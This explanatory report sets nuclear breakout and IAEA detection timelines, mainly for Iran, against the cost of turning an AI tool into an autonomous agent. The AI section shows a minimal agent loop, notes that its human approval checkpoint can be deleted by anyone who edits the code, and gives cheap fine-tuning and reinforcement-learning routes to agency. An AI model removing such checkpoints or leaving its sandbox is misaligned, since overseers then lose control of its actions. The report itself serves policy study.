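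The size of the stock matters mainly up to the amount needed for one bomb. Beyond that it still helps a little, because an operator with uranium to spare can leave more uranium-235 in the waste and so do less enrichment work. Starting from 60% and discarding waste at 20%, the plant would use about 49 kg of feed instead of 42 kg, but do only about 62 SWU of work instead of 122. A larger stock also shortens the wait for a second and third bomb.

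All these capacities are tiny by commercial standards. In MIT's worked example, producing 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3%, roughly a year's fuel for a large power reactor, takes about 88,000 SWU, which is enough separative work to make material for about eighteen bombs. A plant that could do this in a year could produce one bomb's worth from natural uranium in about 20 days, or from uranium already enriched to 5% in about six. A country that can fuel even one large reactor from its own plant therefore has a very short calculated breakout time, whatever its intentions. Capacity limits can make that time long only if they keep the plant too small to fuel a large reactor.

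### The one-year target of 2015

Iran's plants were that small, which is partly why the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement could use breakout time as a target. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former American official recalls that the US team was told to extend breakout time to a year and hold it there for a decade or more. The official put the initial breakout time at a matter of weeks, while Henderson put it at two or three months.

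The same article compares the inputs to sliders. If a negotiator lets one go up, another has to come down to keep the breakout time steady. Before the deal, Iran had 12,000 kg of uranium, some of it enriched to nearly 20%, and 19,000 centrifuges of various types. The deal allowed it to keep 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and to enrich uranium with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges.

A rough calculation gives a breakout time of about a year under those limits, but only if the centrifuges perform towards the lower end of Heinonen's range. The 300 kg limit referred to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, so it allowed about 203 kg of uranium. That is just over a quarter of the 3.67% enriched uranium needed as feed for one bomb, and Iran would have had to start from natural uranium for the rest. The total enrichment work comes to about 3,940 SWU. The 5,060 machines would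 take a little over nine months to do this at 1 SWU each per year, or about twelve and a half months at 0.75.

Neither limit would have done this alone. With 5,060 machines at 1 SWU each and an unlimited stock of uranium enriched to 3.67%, the time would have been about four months. With the small stock but all 9,000 machines running in 2015, it would have been about five months.

The effect was also temporary. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that breakout time would stay at twelve months or more for over a decade. Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* predicted that it would start to fall after ten years, as restrictions on advanced centrifuges eased. It began to fall much sooner, after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran then installed more centrifuges and enriched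 uranium past the limit.

### What the figure leaves out

Much of the appeal of a breakout time is that it is easy to compare with the time other governments need to respond. But Crisis Group complained during the negotiations that the measure was "deceptively simple".

Levite and Dalton object that the figure covers only bomb material, not the rest of a weapon. It even leaves out the time needed to turn the plant's gas product into metal parts, which the IAEA estimates separately as a conversion time. Henderson found that some people thought Iran would need two years to assemble a bomb, while others assumed it might have done most of the work already. The gap between those estimates is far longer than the one-month breakout time in his example.

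Public debate often loses the distinction. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) complained that many people took eight weeks to bomb material to mean eight weeks to a weapon, and that the Obama administration's case for the deal benefited from the mistake. (Almost any agreement looks good beside eight weeks.)

A country can also shorten the rest of the path to a weapon without changing its breakout time. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes Iran doing this after the regional conflict turned against it in 2024. By that account, its leaders decided that brandishing the programme could invite an attack, so they quietly advanced the work on a weapon instead of dashing for one. If so, Iran was getting closer to a bomb, but calculations based on stocks and centrifuges could not have shown it.

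Secret plants are a more basic difficulty, because the usual calculation counts only the facilities that inspectors know about. According to the Arms Control Association, American intelligence agencies judged that if Iran decided to build weapons, it would more likely use undeclared facilities. James Acton had warned of such an atomic "sneak-out" in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014). A secret attempt would probably take longer, but a long breakout time is meant to give other countries time to act, and they cannot act on an attempt they have not noticed. Gary Samore of Brandeis University therefore treats a dash at Iran's declared plants as only one of three scenarios for producing uranium enriched to 90%, each with its own time frame.

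Henderson's month assumes that the centrifuges run perfectly, which he thought unlikely even without the foreign sabotage that had repeatedly plagued Iran's machines. Breakdowns would make the real time longer, but other errors can make an estimate too long. In a piece summarised in the Belfer Center's *How to Make Sure Iran's One Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does not Shrink*, Heinonen and Henderson warned that nobody knew the exact efficiency of the IR-1 centrifuge, so American estimates might understate Iran's capacity. FPRI objected that the official figure for the deal assumed Iran would not bring more centrifuges into operation once it broke out, which a government racing for a bomb would have every reason to do.

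Finally, the calculation assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, as Sweeney's simulation does. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* also stresses this limit. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* questions whether a sensible government would dash for a bomb at all. A state with one crude bomb is an obvious target for a preventive strike and would have nothing left to retaliate with. A government that took this seriously would want several bombs before anyone noticed, which makes the time to the first one less important. An article in War on the Rocks argued that monitoring and the American military's ability to react deserved as much attention as the breakout estimate.

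Despite these objections, the estimate is useful for comparing two possible agreements with the same country. Most of the missing factors can be treated as the same in both cases, so the formula shows fairly reliably which agreement leaves more time. Breakout time is much less useful for judging how close a particular government is to having a weapon, or for comparing countries with different intentions.

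### Iran after the inspectors lost access

Even the narrow calculation needs someone to count the uranium and the centrifuges. In Iran, the counting stopped in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites.

On 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, 184.1 kg at up to 20% and about 6,000 kg at up to 5%. If all 440.9 kg was at 60%, it was enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. This is the last estimate of the stock, and it appears in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the agency's board dated 4 June 2026.

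Most of the work of enriching this stock to 90% had also already been done. Making 440.9 kg of 60% uranium from natural uranium takes about 48,700 SWU, or eight years at Henderson's hypothetical plant. Enriching all of it to 90% would take only another 1,300 SWU. If an attack destroys a country's centrifuges after it has built up such a stock, the country still has most of the enrichment work done, unless the attack also destroys the uranium or puts it out of reach.

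The IAEA does not know whether that happened. In its June report, it said it could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. It also had no current inventory of centrifuges, a problem that dates from February 2021, when inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the beginning of June 2026, but Iran has not given them access to its other declared facilities or any information about them.

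Some of the missing uranium had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, but such images cannot establish whether anyone moved the uranium. The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge". Al-Monitor (2026) explains that this means losing track of material after going too long without oversight. If inspectors returned, they would have to find the material and measure it again rather than rely on the old figures.

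Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency wrote in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

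Both parts of the breakout formula are therefore unknown, so the range of possible answers is very wide. If the 60% uranium survived and Iran has a working plant of 500 SWU a year, it could make enough material for one bomb in about three months. Such a plant would need only 100 to 170 centrifuges at the ratings Henderson gives for the more advanced types. If Iran can't reach any of its enriched uranium and the same plant has to start from natural uranium, it would take more than nine years. If no centrifuges work, the formula gives no finite time.

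Intelligence can narrow this range, but governments may read it differently. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* found that American and Israeli assessments of the strikes diverged, although the two countries had relied on shared intelligence beforehand. The IAEA told Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it would be unable to rule out diversion of declared material, which is not a finding that diversion occurred. The formula gives Iran a breakout time of one week only if we assume an intact stock and a working plant of 6,000 SWU a year, and inspectors can currently confirm neither.

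## Conversion times and timely detection in nuclear inspection

An inspector who has just checked a store of plutonium needs to know how soon to check it again. The IAEA's 1972 standard inspection agreement under the non-proliferation treaty gives only a general aim, "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. The agreement did not define "timely" or "significant", so the agency asked a group of outside experts to put numbers on them.

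The group submitted its figures in 1977, and they have lasted a long time. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and that the agency accepted them as such.

### How much material counts

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the significant quantity as 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in processing and manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

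The figure of 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium looks too high. A plant needs 541 kg of 5% uranium to make material for one bomb, and that contains only about 27 kg of uranium-235. A country could therefore take enough for two bombs without reaching 75 kg. Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made a similar calculation for 20% uranium. He also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. If he is right, a country could divert enough for a bomb while staying well below the amount inspectors try to detect.

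### From material to metal parts

Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. It is added to breakout time. The IAEA's estimates of conversion time depend on the form of the material.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
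| The same, in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Pure compounds such as plutonium oxide tend towards the lower end of the one-to-three-week range. Iran's 60% enriched uranium falls in the same one-to-three-week category because it is well above the IAEA's 20% threshold for highly enriched uranium.

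The goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition of the glossary, published by the IAEA (2002). Each goal is the target time for detecting an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity, and the agency used it to decide how often inspectors should visit. (A similar table for AI would list permitted systems, with the time needed to turn each into a forbidden one.)

The conversion times assume that the state already has all the plants it needs to process the material and shape the metal. They also assume that its engineers have tested the methods, for instance by making dummy parts from a substitute material, and have made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The estimates exclude the time to move the material to the processing plant and to assemble the weapon afterwards.

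Few states would be this well prepared, but inspectors usually can't prove that a state isn't, because the IAEA's mandate doesn't cover most work on the weapon itself. The Hiroshima bomb also provides some historical support for the shortest estimate. Cochran reconstructed the deliveries of enriched uranium to Los Alamos in July 1945 and concluded that the laboratory made the bomb's last uranium parts in nine days or less. The rest of the bomb was already prepared, as the IAEA assumes.

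### The margin left by a monthly inspection

For an inspection to give useful warning, other governments must have time to act on it before the state finishes the parts:

detection time + response time < conversion time

Detection time runs from the diversion to its discovery, and response time runs from the discovery until other governments have stopped the state. The response window is the conversion time left after detection, and it has to be longer than the response time.

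Suppose a state keeps 80 kg of separated plutonium as oxide powder in sealed cans, and inspectors check the cans every 30 days. The state removes 8 kg as soon as the inspectors leave. By the IAEA's estimate, it could have finished metal parts between day 7 and day 21. The inspectors discover that cans are missing on day 30, which is 9 to 23 days too late, so the response window is negative even before allowing any time for diplomacy.

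More frequent visits would help only if conversion took longer than the response. If conversion took 21 days and governments needed 14 days to respond, inspectors would have to discover the loss in less than a week. If conversion took seven days, no inspection schedule would be enough, because the response alone would take twice as long. Cameras and electronic seals that raised an immediate alarm could cut the detection time almost to zero, but governments would still have to complete their response within a week.

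Cochran found it "puzzling" that the IAEA allowed a month to detect the loss of material that it thought a state could convert in days. He would set each detection goal at the lower end of the range of conversion times. But he thought those times were far too short for diplomacy. Ten days would not be enough for the IAEA's staff to prepare a report for the agency's board and for the board to report to the UN Security Council.

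The goals for irradiated fuel (three months) and low-enriched uranium (one year) have a similar problem. Each is the upper end of the material's conversion range, so if detection takes as long as the goal allows, it comes no earlier than the day the state finishes the parts. All these are worst cases, in which the state acts straight after a visit and has everything ready. A state that still had to build a workshop would need longer, which would leave more time to respond.

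### Plants that cannot measure 8 kg

Inspectors can count sealed cans, but a reprocessing plant is much harder to check because plutonium flows through it in solution, and some leaves with the waste and some builds up inside the equipment. Operators compare the amount in their records with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, so inspectors have to judge when it is too large to be measurement error.

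Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, returned to a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT had published in 1990. It gives the smallest loss, E, that accounting can be expected to reveal:

E = 3.29 × σ × A

A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between full inventories, and σ is the measurement error as a fraction of that amount. The 3.29 is the sum of two equal margins of 1.645 standard deviations. One limits the false alarm rate to 5%, and the other gives a 95% chance of detecting a real loss.

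For the large Japanese plant at Rokkasho, Marvin Miller assumed an error of 1% and one full inventory a year. He calculated that the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, which implies that about 7,500 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year. On these figures, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg is only about 6%, barely higher than the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold, but this would cause more false alarms, each of which might interrupt the plant's operation.

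In theory, weekly inventories would solve the problem, because only about 144 kg would pass through the plant between them and E would fall to roughly 5 kg. But Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman note in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, which would leave little time for processing. The alternative is to measure the plutonium while it is moving through the equipment, which is less precise. They also quote Shirley Johnson, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho and acknowledged in 2006 that the system could not come close to detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

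Explaining a discrepancy can take years. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai-mura in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Much of it was probably stuck inside the equipment, but measurements from outside were too imprecise to rule out a diversion of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and by November 1996 it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg, still more than one significant quantity.

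The second case was a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. Solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium escaped from a pipe, and the plant's accounts did not show a problem for eight months. Euratom, the European inspectorate, had the same one-month goal as the IAEA and access to the operator's records, but it did not raise the alarm. The cause was innocent, as it apparently was at Tokai-mura. Both plants used advanced accounting methods and had no evident reason to deceive anyone, so a government that was hiding a diversion would be harder to catch.

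Highly enriched uranium raises a different problem. Civilian enrichment plants do not normally make it, so inspectors have to notice when one starts. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated misuse of such plants and found that timely detection was a challenge at large modern ones. Kuperman and his co-authors give the example of Iran, where inspectors visited about once every two weeks in the early 2010s. That was often enough because enriching material for a bomb would have taken more than two months. With twelve times as many centrifuges, Iran could have enriched the material between visits.

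### Inspecting the whole state

For many years the IAEA set its inspection effort mainly by the type of plant and material, on the assumption that any state might have everything else it needed for a bomb. It also concentrated on the sites that states had declared. In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme that inspectors had missed. The agency responded by looking at each state as a whole. From 1997 it also offered states an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including the right to take environmental samples outside declared sites.

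The new method starts with acquisition path analysis. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) sets out the steps. Analysts list every technically plausible way the state could get material for a bomb and work out what it would have to do at each stage. They then rank the paths by importance, decide which activities inspectors need to be able to detect on each, and choose inspections and other measures accordingly.

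If a state has one reactor and no other major nuclear plant, one plausible path to a weapon is to remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant. Inspectors can detect the removal by counting the spent fuel. To detect the reprocessing, they might take samples at research institutes and study what the state's scientists are working on.

The analysis covers the state's nuclear plants and technical abilities, but not whether its government wants a bomb. The IAEA considers the state's record of cooperation separately, when it plans inspections and evaluates the results. The IAEA excludes politics from the analysis so that it can treat states alike, but this also excludes the political signs that Chew, in his article on latency, thought would give the earliest warning.

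The method allows fewer inspections in some states. If the agency finds no sign of secret nuclear work and concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can relax the timeliness goals there. This is consistent with the timely-detection condition because a state without a secret processing plant would have to build one before it could use diverted material. Its real conversion time is therefore longer, and inspectors can take longer to notice a loss.

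Kuperman and his co-authors doubt that the agency can be confident enough about this, because its conclusion has to be right about every hidden site in the country, and the state must also be unable to send the material abroad for processing. Lyman reports that even the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the additional protocol could not guarantee the discovery of all undeclared work. Lyman would rather improve the accounting at declared plants than accept weaker accounting in return for a wider search. The wider search is still worthwhile, because perfect accounts at declared plants would not have exposed Iraq's secret programme. Relaxing checks on separated plutonium is the weaker part of the bargain, because if the agency missed one hidden workshop, conversion could take a week or so instead of many months.

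### Deterrence without timely warning

Defenders of inspection can reply that it need not always detect diversion before a bomb is finished. The agreement's stated aim includes deterrence, and a government may decide against diversion because it might be caught, even if it would probably finish the bomb first. The IAEA expects this effect to be significant, though it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

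Unpredictable visits make the argument stronger. In the plutonium example, the state was safe because it knew that nobody would come for 30 days. If inspectors came at random, still averaging one visit every 30 days, there would be a 21% chance of a visit within seven days and a 50% chance within 21 days. That would be a poor warning system, but a government might well hesitate to take the risk. Diverting more material also raises the risk of detection. At Rokkasho, a state that diverted ten bombs' worth of plutonium within a year would have roughly a 28% chance of setting off the accounting alarm, compared with 6% for one bomb's worth.

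Discovery can also come before any material goes missing. Iran Watch's *Assessing Iran's Plutonium Reprocessing Capabilities* cites the US Department of Energy's view that the risk of discovery begins when a government decides to build a secret plant. Recruiting people, buying equipment and putting up a building might each give it away. The worst-case conversion times start only after this work is complete, so they leave out what may be the best opportunity for detection. Iran Watch cautions, however, that most of the work might go unnoticed for much or all of its duration.

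The IAEA can act quickly once it becomes suspicious. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) describe a procedure that gives inspectors access to the centrifuge halls on two hours' notice. If the state refuses, or if inspectors find serious misuse, the director general could call a board meeting within hours. Goldston and colleagues consider this prospect a powerful deterrent. But a board meeting does not stop a weapons programme, and the deterrent depends on what governments do afterwards.

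Iran shows how slow that can be. The IAEA (2026) reports that at the end of July 2025 it reminded Iran that its timely detection goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that a check of the stock was already overdue. On 7 November it sent another reminder, about a missing report on the bombed sites. On 20 November the board asked for an update before each of its quarterly meetings. In February 2026, PBS reported, Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. In October the director general went to the Security Council with his request for immediate access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes.

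Everyone knew within weeks that inspections in Iran had lapsed, but more than a year of reminders and meetings has not restored them. Iran is an unusual case, because two countries had already bombed the sites that inspectors needed to visit, which was a harsher punishment than most violators could expect. Even so, a government watching these events would have little reason to fear the diplomatic part of the response.

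Deterrence is also less reliable against thieves. Lyman points out that terrorists are immune to the political pressure that might make a state give material back. If a small group needed only one weapon, discovering the theft a month later might make no difference.

Cochran concludes, more drastically, that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a bomb's worth of any material they could convert faster than other governments can respond. He would also deny them enrichment plants and all but the smallest reprocessing facilities, and he wanted even small-scale reprocessing research to stop. Jones takes much the same position in *Washington's Comprehensive Solution to Iran's Nuclear Program Destined to Be Neither*, and would extend the ban to fresh reactor fuel that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. His article, like Cochran's and Lyman's papers, appears on the website of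 the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American policy group.

Such a ban would lengthen the conversion time, which more frequent inspections cannot do. A country that held only spent fuel would first have to build a reprocessing plant, and one with only low-enriched fuel would need centrifuges. Inspectors would then mostly be looking for secret plants, and Cochran himself thinks a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide. He adds that a declared plant makes it easier to hide a second one, because the state can claim that parts for the secret plant are for the declared one. The ban would apply to Japan and the Netherlands as much as to Iran, and their governments would have to give up plants they have run for decades under inspection.

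## How a tool is turned into an agent, and what it costs

Converting an AI tool into an agent means turning a language model that only answers questions into a system that carries out a long task by itself. A developer can add a loop, access to actions and some form of memory with ordinary programming. Fine-tuning on recorded agent work and reinforcement learning in practice environments go further by changing the model's weights, and they account for most of the cost.

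### A loop of six lines

For Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, the loop is what makes a system an agent. The system plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A scaffold that does this can be very short:

```
history = instructions + task
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply contains "finished": stop
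    result = run(action in reply)
    history = history + reply + result
```

The fifth line turns the model's text into an action. If a programmer replaces that line with one that shows the reply to the user and stops, the program becomes a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011 would have needed little more than these six lines.

In a halfway version, a person approves each action before it runs. Reid and colleagues describe such approval checkpoints as a way to control how independently an agent can act. In the code above, a checkpoint is one extra condition on the fifth line, and anyone who can edit the program can remove it.

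*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for a working scaffold of this kind in its appendix. On each turn, the model must explain its reasoning and then write exactly one command for the computer's shell, the text interface programmers use to edit files and run programs. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and this repeats for up to 35 turns. The model only needs to be able to write text in the right format.

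The systems that the "run" line can reach determine what the agent can affect. A shell is enough to write and test software. Researchers usually confine the shell to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no damage, and may block its access to the internet. Other scaffolds connect the same loop to a web browser, a spreadsheet or a company's customer records. Much of this step consists of granting permissions and supplying passwords.

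Memory is the "history" in the code. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send it the whole history every time. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) replayed recordings of real coding agents and found that a typical request contained about 89,000 tokens, most of them repeated from the previous turn. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, longer jobs need a scaffold that saves notes and retrieves them when relevant.

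### The same loop with different models

Reid and colleagues call the software around the model "necessary but not sufficient" for a good agent, and attribute much of the recent improvement in agents to training by the companies that make the models.

Xu and colleagues showed how much the model matters by testing several models in the same scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported bug in a real software project so that the project's tests pass. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion weights, fixed 5.0% of the bugs. Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, fixed 8.4%. Klear-AgentForge-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned for agentic coding, is no bigger than Qwen3-8B but fixed 26.6%.

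The loop technically made Qwen3-8B an agent, but not one anyone would use. Agent training helped far more than a fourfold increase in size, at least for small models on this kind of task.

Agent training may also have weakened the model's other abilities. Klear-AgentForge-8B solved 21.7% of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 44.6% for Qwen3-8B, and was much worse at finding a single fact planted in a long text (68.3% compared with 98.8%). The two models may differ in other ways, so agent training may not be the whole cause. Still, Aguirre's strictest rules apply to systems that combine autonomy with generality and intelligence, and a conversion that takes few resources could add autonomy while reducing generality and intelligence.

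### Training on recorded work

The next step is to show the model recordings of how an agent behaves. Each recording contains a task, followed by the agent's reasoning, its commands and the computer's responses. Developers usually fine-tune the model only on the agent's own words and commands. When Nvidia researchers also trained a model to predict the computer's responses, its later results got worse.

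The early evidence that such steps are cheap comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed methods of improving a finished model, including access to tools, better prompts and scaffolds. To put the methods on one scale, they calculated a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose developers trained a model with an amount of computing C, and the improved version performs as well as an ordinary model that needed a larger amount, C′. Then:

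compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the method improved performance on that test as much as five times the training computation would have. Most of the methods the team reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The fine-tuning for these methods typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

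One of the examples, Toolformer, was a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other aids. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The fine-tuning cost about 0.1% of the original training. An agent scaffold called LATS gained more than 10 on a programming test with no extra training at all, though it cost about 80 times as much to run. (Scaffolds can move the cost from training to use, which matters little to someone who wants to carry out one task and a lot to someone serving millions of customers.)

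By this accounting, more than 99% of the work is done once a model has been pretrained, compared with 97% once uranium has been enriched to 60%. But this comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is. A compute-equivalent gain applies to one kind of test, and Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results, had limited confidence in each estimate, and left out the cost of labour. Much of the review also shows that improving a model is cheap, which is weaker evidence that making one act on its own is cheap, since a model that can use a calculator, for example, is mostly a better tool.

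*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents directly and used far less data. It used 78 tasks in software development and research. Four doctoral students worked through them with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, acting as the agent, and kept trying until each task succeeded. The recordings of this work averaged 42,400 tokens each. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, on these recordings raised its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%.

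The amount of data is tiny compared with what the model had already seen:

78 × 42,400 ≈ 3.3 million tokens

3.3 million / 23 trillion ≈ 1 / 7,000,000

The 23 trillion is the total number of tokens in GLM-4.5's earlier training, according to its developers' technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025). The fraction would be multiplied by the number of passes if the model trained on the recordings several times, but would still be tiny.

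GLM-4.5 was already an agent before it was trained on the 78 examples. If it had been a tool, the one-seven-millionth ratio would be alarming for any tool-only regime. During mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, its developers trained it on many artificially generated recordings of agents at work. They then trained a separate expert on agent tasks and transferred its skills to the final model. They advertised GLM-4.5 as the second-best model they had tested on agentic benchmarks. The 78 examples therefore improved an existing agent, and making it an agent had already taken part of the 23 trillion tokens and the training that followed.

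There are also two reasons to doubt the size of the improvement. The paper illustrates its queries with a request to build the board game Gomoku in stages, from a basic web page to an advanced computer opponent, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is almost the same. If that example comes from the training set, some of the gain may come from familiarity with the task. The average score on seven other measures of coding and tool use, run in the same command-line scaffold, rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%.

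Choosing the right recordings was harder than one might expect from how few were used. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on three other collections of agent recordings, two lowered its AgencyBench score, to 29.2% and 36.7%, and the third, which contained 10,000 examples, raised it by less than three points. Fine-tuning can easily make a model a worse agent, so someone who wanted to convert one would probably need several attempts.

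### Practice and reward

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise instead of only imitating recordings. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, say developers need an environment, tasks and a grader for this. The environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, determines which actions are possible and what they do. Each task sets a goal in that environment, and the grader scores the result.

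A common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. The simplest version weights each attempt by the difference between its score and the average, so it makes each success more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each failure less likely with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

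Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model tasks it can't yet do. If every task were equally hard, a model with a 5% success rate would get at least one success in eight attempts on only about a third of the tasks. A model with a 26.6% success rate would do so on more than 90% of them. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model could already solve at least 2% or 3% of the time.

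Xu and colleagues gave both of their 8-billion-weight models about the same amount of practice. Each run used four graphics processors (GPUs) for about 72 hours, or 288 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $900 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Qwen3-8B improved very little on SWE-bench Verified, from 5.0% to 6.2% with ordinary GRPO and to 7.0% with the team's own variant. Klear-AgentForge-8B, which was already an agent, made a larger but still modest gain, from 26.6% to 28.0% with ordinary GRPO and to 30.2% with the variant.

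*Correctness vs Efficiency*, by Zheng, Chambon and colleagues at Meta (2026), studies how strictly to grade computer programs, but it also reports the computing time for each stage. It includes a larger run, in which a model with 32 billion weights practised agentic coding on 256 GPUs for about 16 hours, or roughly 4,100 GPU-hours. At the same assumed price, that would cost about $12,000.

For another part of the project, the model had to use a Python interpreter that could feed input to its programs. It did not do this reliably, so the researchers first had to teach it. They put a few examples in the instructions and gave the model full credit for solving a problem with the interpreter straight away, partial credit for less direct use, and a smaller penalty for failing if it had at least tried. They then fine-tuned the original model on 276,000 of the successes and repeated the process with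 a second tool that tested whether programs were fast enough.

Teaching the model to use the tools took about 9,700 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the final practice run that followed, but less than two days on 256 GPUs. The model generated its own recordings, so it did not need a better agent to imitate, whereas Xiao and colleagues had needed GPT-5 for theirs. A developer without access to a leading agent would have to use something like the Meta method, at least for skills that nobody had already recorded and published.

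The result was still narrow. The model could make at most six tool calls per attempt, and every problem had a right answer that a computer could check. Reid and colleagues point out that agent training works best in software because computers can check the results. In law, a qualified person has to judge the work, and long-term planning may have no right answer to check against. Converting a tool into a general agent therefore probably costs more than converting one for programming tasks.

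### AI that builds agents

GPU-hours don't measure the engineers' work. Zheng and colleagues' appendix describes weeks' worth of decisions about rewards, filters and settings, and a beginner with the same GPUs could easily waste all the computing time. Zhou and colleagues tested how much of this work AI can now do. Their benchmark, published in November 2026, gives AI agents without internet access six tasks from the development of a new agent and compares their results with those of established human-built systems on the same hardware.

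In one job, the AI had six hours to write a scaffold for coding agents, using only Python's standard library. The human-built reference was Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial scaffold. Zhou and colleagues tested each scaffold with three models on writing fast programs for GPUs and fixing bugs.

In another job, the AI had twelve hours and four GPUs to turn GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, into a coding agent using reinforcement learning. It started with a minimal framework and 655 practice tasks, and had to write most of the training system itself. The score was the average success rate on two sets of tasks that the AI could not train on, one from SWE-bench Verified. The reference for comparison was a published expert recipe, run with the same time and hardware.

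| Builder | Scaffold score | API cost | Trained agent's score | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-built reference | 0.438 | – | 0.539 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.468 | $85.27 | 0.533 | $61.51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.309 | $2.17 | 0.530 | $10.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.322 | $21.60 | 0.517 | $84.83 |
| Kimi K3 (in Claude Code) | 0.421 | $3.46 | 0.422 | $12.28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (in Codex) | 0.285 | $0.14 | 0.442 | $1.03 |
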